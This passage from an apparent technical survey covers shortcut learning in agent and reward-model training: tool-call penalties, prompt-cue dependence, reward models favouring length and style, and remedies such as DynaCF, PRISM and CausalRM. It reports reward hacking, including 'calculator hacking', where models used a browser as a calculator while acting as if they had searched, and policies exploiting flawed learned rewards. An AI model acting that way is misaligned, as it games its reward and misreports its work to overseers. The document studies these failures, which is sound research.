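The proposed remedy is to add feedback on the tool calls themselves. A judge model, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the name of the tool and what the agent entered into it. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. With $n$ unnecessary calls, the reward becomes

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}-0.5\,n$$

A correct answer after one unnecessary search therefore earns 0.5. After two it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer without any calls.

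With this penalty, agents trained with the search cues searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, whether or not the cue was present. They were about as accurate as agents trained without cues, or slightly more accurate. Unlike balancing the training data, using the penalty doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

However, an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have the same search rates on mathematics. The researchers report no results on factual questions with the penalty applied, so it is unclear whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

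The reward leaves room for useful searches. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points and the judge wrongly rejects a share $q$ of such searches. The expected gain from searching is $0.3-0.5q$, which is positive when $q$ is below 60%. If a search adds only 10 points, the limit is 20%.

The judge could make such mistakes for several reasons. A competent model may know a fact that this agent has to look up. A mixed task, such as comparing the populations of two cities, may require both a search and a calculation, and a judge that treats it as arithmetic might reject the search. The judge also doesn't see the agent's earlier steps, so it can't tell whether a repeated call follows a failed one.

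Its instructions also treat double-checking as unnecessary, although people sometimes value it. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for efficient tool use, people compared pairs of agent runs. When two runs differed only in the number of tool calls, people preferred the one with fewer calls exactly half the time. Some extra calls were wasteful, but others checked that a plan was feasible.

Other evidence suggests that discouraging tool use can suppress useful calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts against unnecessary calls also reduced necessary ones. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

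Measuring what the agent itself can do without the tool would avoid relying on the judge's idea of a competent model. *ToolVision* (2026) does this for image-processing tools by comparing a model's attempts at each question with and without tools before reinforcement learning. Training then gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where correct answers usually required it. Similarly, *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes extra searches only on questions the model can answer from its own knowledge. Neither study tested planted cues, so it is unclear how well these methods would remove a shortcut.

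### When the training prompt becomes the cue

An agent can also become dependent on the ordinary wording of its training prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CHART*, trained a search agent to send several queries at once instead of one at a time. Their reward depended on correct answers and formatting, so the agent learned this habit only because it helped. After training with a single system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, the agent used parallel searches at these rates:

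| System prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompt | 63% | 91% |
| Other prompts that encouraged parallel searches | 37% | 45% |
| Prompts that did not mention them | 5% | 2% |

Here the problem is that a useful habit disappears with the cue, while in *Spurious Tool Use* a useless habit appears with it.

Mixing more prompts did not solve the problem. An agent trained on all 33 prompts used parallel searches on only 1% of turns when the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers attribute this to GRPO, which needs attempts to differ so that it can compare them. With few prompts, the agent soon searches in parallel in every attempt, which leaves nothing to compare. With many prompts, there are too few attempts under each one. All runs had 200 steps, so a large mixture might work with longer training.

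To solve this, they trained the agent on three prompts at a time and replaced each prompt after the agent used parallel searches on at least 85% of turns under it. On 12 new prompts, this agent searched in parallel on 89% of turns, compared with at most 5% for agents trained on fixed sets. It also answered 51.3% of questions correctly, versus 40.6% for the agent trained on a single prompt. With nine prompts at a time, however, parallel searches fell to 3%. Randomizing a cue may therefore fail if the agent gets too little practice with each version.

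Developers of other agents describe related problems. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that coding agents trained with one format for tool calls make more malformed calls when the format changes. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), developers rename tools and rewrite the tools' descriptions during training to discourage agents from relying on fixed names.

Changing even a single noun in an instruction can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested agents in a text-based household where the training instructions always named objects by the environment's own labels. Rewording the instructions lowered one 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 95.8% to 61.8%, and synonyms caused the largest drop. When asked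 to put a "novel" in the "end table" instead of a "book" in the "sidetable", such agents usually succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The 7-billion-parameter models could still interpret most synonyms, matching nearly 80% of them correctly when given the full list of labels. Some of the agents' hesitation was also reasonable, because an agent looking for a "novel" can't rule out that an unopened drawer contains an object with that exact label. A program that replaced synonyms with the closest labels seen so far raised the agent's overall success rate from 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining.

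### Needless calls without a planted cue

Formatting text can influence tool use even if nobody has planted a correlation. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of coding prompts that differed only in a verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb determined whether the model called a tool. When they removed everything around the request except the template showing how to format a tool call, the model almost always called a tool with either verb, but it hardly ever called one without the template.

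A general effect of formatting doesn't explain the result for the answer-format instruction in *Spurious Tool Use*, though, because the untrained agent searched on only 0.2% of the DeepMath problems that included the instruction.

Needless tool calls also occur in deployed systems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's models used the browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched. The researchers measured it in about 35 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. They class it as reward hacking and don't link it to a cue in the prompt.

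*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models searched on questions that no search could answer. Logs of such calls can show that an agent wastes effort, but testing whether a particular phrase triggers them requires giving the agent the same question without it.

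## Reward models that score length, style and other surface features

The agents in the tool-use experiments earned reward for a correct final answer, which a program could check, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation of a tax form is clear. For tasks like these, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit it.

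### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a person chose, and the answer $y_l$ that the person rejected. The reward model gives each answer a number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

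Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, people are expected to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs. $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Now suppose that the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The reward model can also read a sign of quality, such as whether the argument is coherent, which points to the better answer in 90% of pairs. Let $q$ be +1 if the first answer looks better and −1 if the second does, and let $l$ be +1 or −1 depending on which is longer. If the two signs err independently, the loss is lowest when

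$$r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\,q+\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\,l\approx 2.20\,q+1.39\,l$$

Length gets a weight of 1.39 because it makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, lowering the average loss from 0.325 to 0.252. But it never changes which answer scores higher, because the other feature has a larger weight, 2.20. The reward model picks the better answer in 90% of pairs with or without length, so testing its accuracy on new pairs of the same kind can't reveal that it relies on length.

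As with the brake light, observing length and changing it lead to different predictions. The longer answer is better in 80% of these pairs, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Suppose the score keeps rising by 1.39 for each step of length, where one step is the typical gap between two answers. Two steps of padding then add 2.77, more than the 2.20 for an answer that looks better. Padding is also easier to learn than sound reasoning. As the policy pads more, length becomes less correlated with quality, but the score still rises.

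Developers usually restrain the policy by penalizing it for moving away from the model it started as. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This penalty limits padding but doesn't remove the incentive for it. If the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one step, and length is independent of everything else the reward model scores, the optimal policy's answers are $1.39/\beta$ steps longer on average, or about 1.4 steps at $\beta=1$ and 7 steps at $\beta=0.2$.

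### Learned rewards in gridworlds and Atari games

Researchers first studied such errors in simple control tasks, where they could compare the learned reward with the true one. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained reward models directly on the true reward instead of on comparisons, which should have made learning easier.

In one task, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The reward model received images of the grid before and after each move. Gradient saliency showed that its output depended almost entirely on the second image, even though the true rule needs the first to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the model had instead learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal is visible after the move.

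They tested this guess with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the model's output was close to 1. With two goals, one of which the agent had just covered, the output was close to 0 instead of 1, and with many goals it was strongly negative.

Yet policies trained on this faulty reward did about as well as those trained on the true one, even in a version of the task with two goals. In that version, reaching a goal scored about 0 and everything else slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

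In Atari games, the saliency maps highlighted the ball in *Breakout* but the displayed score in *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The maps differ because the *Seaquest* score display changes in the same frame as the reward, while the *Breakout* display changes one step too late to be useful. In *Seaquest*, the reward model therefore only has to detect that some pixels have changed. Removing the score display left the *Breakout* model's output unchanged but made the *Seaquest* model's output much noisier.

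They then trained policies with and without the display. The reward models had all learned from frames that showed it:

| Game | Return of policy trained on true reward | Return of policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| *Breakout*, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| *Seaquest*, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| *Seaquest*, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

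These returns are poor evidence of what the reward models relied on. In *Seaquest*, hiding the score lowered the return from the learned reward by 24% and the return from the true reward by 47%. In *Breakout*, where the reward model did not use the score display, the return from the learned reward still fell by 37%. Some of these drops may be due to chance, or the policies themselves may have used the score.

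Another weakness of saliency for reward models is that it treats all changes in the output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the output a lot but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes changes the best policy, though it may barely change the output. Michaud and colleagues therefore used saliency to suggest hypotheses, then tested them with handmade inputs.

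### Robots that earned high scores and failed

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied reward models trained on comparisons. Its three main tasks were simulated: moving a robot arm's tip to a target (*Reacher*), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

The researchers recorded an expert policy, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get recordings of varying quality. Comparing every pair among 324 recordings gave 52,326 comparisons, which they labeled using the true reward. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a policy on the reward model:

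| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reacher* | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward model scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones in all three tasks, so the failures did not come from poor training of the policies. In *Reacher*, the failing policy received an average score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

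In *Reacher*, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the reward model had learned a small positive weight for it. The arm spun far faster than it had in the recordings, so the small weight produced a large score, as with the padding in the length example. A saliency map of the reward model showed only a slight effect of speed. The researchers could explain the spinning only by also plotting how widely each input varied while the policy was running.

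The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the person's head and sometimes behind it. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon had approached from the front, so the reward model had learned to favor a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A difference of −10 cm scores better than 0, even though it means the spoon has gone 10 cm too far.

More comparisons helped, but not enough. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326, while success in *Reacher* rose from 4.0% to 5.3% and 10.0%. The largest dataset was less informative than its size suggests, because all the comparisons came from the same 324 recordings, and few if any of those showed a fast spin or a spoon behind the head. On *HalfCheetah*, the simulated runner, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets, probably because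 the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted which reward model would produce a good policy. When they added realistic noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. In another test, they measured how far a small and a large reward model were from the true reward using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The larger model was closer to the true reward in situations like the recordings (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it in situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

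Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results in *Reacher*. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading cue there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the task depends on.

Removing relevant inputs can be just as harmful. In one comparison, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it.

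### Surface features in judgments of text

Researchers have found that reward models for language often favor long answers, headings and bullet points, confident wording, and agreement with the user, which is called sycophancy when it disregards the truth. A model can also learn to judge reviews by topic if, for example, the positive shoe reviews in its training set all mention color and the negative ones all mention size.

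The direction of a bias depends on the data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ordinary reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores. A length penalty would have made this bias worse.

One way to measure the effect of style is RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies how elaborately each is written. In the Easy part the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. These are results for ordinary reward models and for two remedies, DynaCF and PRISM, described below:

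| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model chose the wrong answer more often than not when that answer was better presented. The remedies didn't remove this effect. Even the best model in the table scored 36 points lower on the Hard part than on the Easy part.

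As with the robots, similar accuracy on comparisons can lead to very different policies. The researchers behind *Factored Causal Representation Learning* trained language models on several reward models and measured how many mathematics problems they solved. InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier methods for making reward models more robust, and CausalRM is the paper's own:

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Problems solved after training |
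|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Before this training, the language model solved 66.9% of the problems. Training with InfoRM made it much worse, although InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate on comparisons than the ordinary reward model. During training, InfoRM's scores diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own, but even then, accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of the decline.

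### Rewriting an answer, and rewriting it again

Researchers can test how much an attribute such as length affects a reward model's score by changing only that attribute of an answer and comparing the two scores. A language model usually does the rewriting, with instructions such as "make this shorter without changing the content". This is a better test than correlating scores with length over many answers, because longer answers may also contain more useful content.

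The rewriting model may also make other changes, such as fixing a typo, removing a hesitant phrase or dropping an example, and any of these could affect the score.

Suppose a long answer scores 5.0, its length contributes 1.0 of that score, and any rewriting adds 0.8 because the reward model gives higher scores to the rewriter's polished style. A version rewritten to be shorter then scores $5.0-1.0+0.8=4.8$. Comparing it with the original suggests that length contributes only 0.2.

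A method called RATE corrects for this by rewriting twice. The rewriting model shortens the answer, then lengthens the shortened version. In the example, the second rewrite scores $5.0+0.8=5.8$, and subtracting the first rewrite's score gives $5.8-4.8=1.0$, the true effect of length. The comparison excludes the original answer, so both versions have the rewriter's style.

This works only if shortening and lengthening have the same side effects. If shortening removes a useful example and lengthening replaces it with filler, both rewrites lack the example, and the test measures the effect of filler. That may be enough for a researcher studying padding, but it doesn't show how the reward model scores length that comes with content.

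Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used rewrites of this kind. They lengthened answers, shortened the lengthened versions, and wrote long versions that drifted off topic. An ordinary reward model scored one length higher than the other in about 75% of pairs. When it compared a long on-topic version with a long off-topic one, it scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time.

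*DynaCF* instead makes the edits with fixed rules, which strip headings and bullet points, remove repetition, replace confident phrases with neutral ones, or shorten an answer that is much longer than its rival. It rejects an edit if the word overlap with the original is below 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code or 85% for mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also preserve every number. Fixed rules don't add a writing style of their own, but *DynaCF* acknowledges that an edit that keeps 55% of the words can still remove something important.

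### Remedies that start from a list of biases

*DynaCF* uses these edits to decide how much each comparison should count in training. It edits the chosen answer and checks how much its lead over the rejected one changes. If the average change is $s$ (plus a penalty when the edited answer loses its lead), the comparison gets the weight

$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

For example, if removing the bullet points shrinks the lead from 1.2 to 0.5, the change is 0.7 and the comparison gets a weight of 0.3. The method recalculates these weights throughout training as the reward model changes.

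The length example shows why this can work. The weight on length was $\ln(0.8/0.2)$. If the pairs in which the better answer is longer count for only a quarter as much as the others, the weight becomes $\ln(0.2/0.2)=0$. However, those pairs then contribute less information about quality.

Updating the weights continually during training gave the 4-billion-parameter model an overall score of 73.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Calculating them only once, before training, gave 66.4%, because the reward model hadn't yet formed the biases that the edits are supposed to expose. With continual updates, also training on the edited answers as additional comparisons lowered the score to between 71.8% and 72.6%, possibly because the edits are good enough for measuring a bias but not for teaching the model which answers are better.

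PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, starts from a list of measurable features. Simple programs measure length and variety of vocabulary, while the language model GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy. The training loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\text{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$K$ is close to 1 if the two answers have similar features and close to 0 if they differ, so the first term gives more weight to pairs in which the listed features can't explain the choice. The second term penalizes any correlation between the scores in a batch and a feature $\Phi_j$. Since $\lambda_1$ is never more than 0.1, the first term can raise a pair's weight by only about 10%, and the second term probably has the larger effect.

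PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, another set of comparisons, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 84.7%. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but it still did 44 points worse on the Hard part than on the Easy part. Removing the correlation with the listed features therefore did not stop style from affecting its scores.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, also start from a known bias but try to remove it from the model's internal representation of the text. Their method, CARD, splits the representation into two parts and trains one to be statistically independent of a label for the bias, such as whether an answer contains a certain phrase. The reward model then takes only that part as input.

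CARD was tested on questions in which the user suggests an answer. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied correct answers, and the test varied how often it did so. In the worst case, CARD was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

For the shoe reviews, the worst-case figures were 60% and 31%. But a reward model that used both parts of CARD's representation scored 55%, so most of this gain came from something other than the separation. The separation did reduce a direct measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. These were small models built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the results may not carry over to the much larger reward models that developers use now.

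### Remedies that don't name the bias

A list of biases is always incomplete, so other researchers have tried to do without one. Ng and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle with several human labelers, under certain assumptions about how their judgments vary. Every labeler must care about all the features that should count, and no irrelevant feature may influence all of them. For example, one person may like long answers and another bullet points, but if both like correct answers, correctness is the only preference they share. If everyone likes long answers, no method can determine from their comparisons alone that length shouldn't count. The paper's experiments cover only the case where the bias is known.

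Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), starts from a list of the qualities that should matter rather than those that shouldn't. A language model rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, such as accuracy, which creates new pairs in which the better answer is known. Crome also adds neutral pairs to teach the reward model what to ignore. Some keep the relevant content the same and vary other features. Others attach answers to an unrelated question, so their usual merits no longer count.

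Listing what makes an answer good may be easier than predicting every bias, but the method doesn't help with qualities left off the list. It also depends on the rewriting model, which could lengthen an answer while making it more accurate, strengthening the correlation between length and accuracy that the method is meant to weaken.

CausalRM requires neither list. It also splits the internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one, labeled causal. Limiting how much information this part can carry helps keep out irrelevant details. As in task scrubbing, training against an adversary removes information from the other part, in this case anything that predicts people's choices. Another network has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the split doesn't lose information.

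The researchers tested CausalRM by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase came before 30% of each. Accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with the same methods trained on clean data. CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions also hardly varied with length.

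The reason the method works is less clear. If a planted phrase predicts people's choices, keeping it in the causal part lowers the training loss. The adversary doesn't prevent this, since it removes such information only from the other part. The main pressure against the phrase is therefore the limit on information. InfoRM has a similar limit but no separation, and it lost 4.0 points in the same test, so the limit may account for much of the improvement.

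CARP, the method of Lu and colleagues, uses a different source of information, which is how well an answer fits its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone, using four answers to each prompt. Padding and flattery look much the same whatever the question was, so they should contribute little to the reconstruction. The reconstruction error $s(x,y)$ is large when an answer has little to do with its prompt. Including it in the training loss has the effect of subtracting it from the reward:

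$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-k\,s(x,y)$$

The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it gave the answer people had chosen a lower error than the one they had rejected in only 48.7% of cases, which is no better than chance. Measuring fit to the prompt can therefore help keep a reward model from favoring padded answers, but it can't replace human judgments.

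CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. In the rewriting test, the model no longer favored one length (48% against 52%), and it chose the on-topic version 64.2% of the time instead of 50.0%. The effect on the final answers was small. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, their average length fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. The raw win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99%, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

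CARP also lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good response to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, which fits the prompt poorly. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off for the most extreme cases, but fit to the prompt is still only a proxy for quality, since a false answer can also fit well.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

In *Amidar*, researchers could change the displayed score without changing the board. An answer's length can't be changed without changing its words, so every test of how length affects the reward depends on someone's judgment that the content has stayed the same.

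Length can also reflect quality. A recipe that gives the oven temperature is longer and more useful than one that doesn't. A method that removes all correlation between length and score could therefore teach the language model to leave out useful details. PRISM's list of features to discount even includes creativity and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, though many people would want a reward model to value both.

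One way to find the right amount is to have people judge the same rewrites as the reward model. If people choose the longer version 60% of the time, the reward model should score it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the model scores it higher by 1.39, only the extra 0.98 is an error. People can be swayed by padding too, so their preference for the longer version may itself be mistaken.

The correlation also breaks differently. An agent that relies on the *Sonic* timer does well until somebody changes the game, but a policy trained on a reward model can break the correlation without any such change, because training pushes it toward answers or movements that the model scores wrongly. Tien and colleagues penalized their robots for straying from the recorded situations, but the policies learned to exploit the penalty too and did even worse.

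They suggest collecting new comparisons as training proceeds, so that the reward model also trains on some of the policy's own mistakes. In the length example, suppose that half of all comparisons now involve padded answers, and the longer answer is better in only 50% of those. The longer answer is then better in 65% of all pairs, and the weight on length falls from 1.39 to $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$. Padding still raises the policy's reward, but by less, so developers would have to repeat the process or give the newer comparisons more weight.
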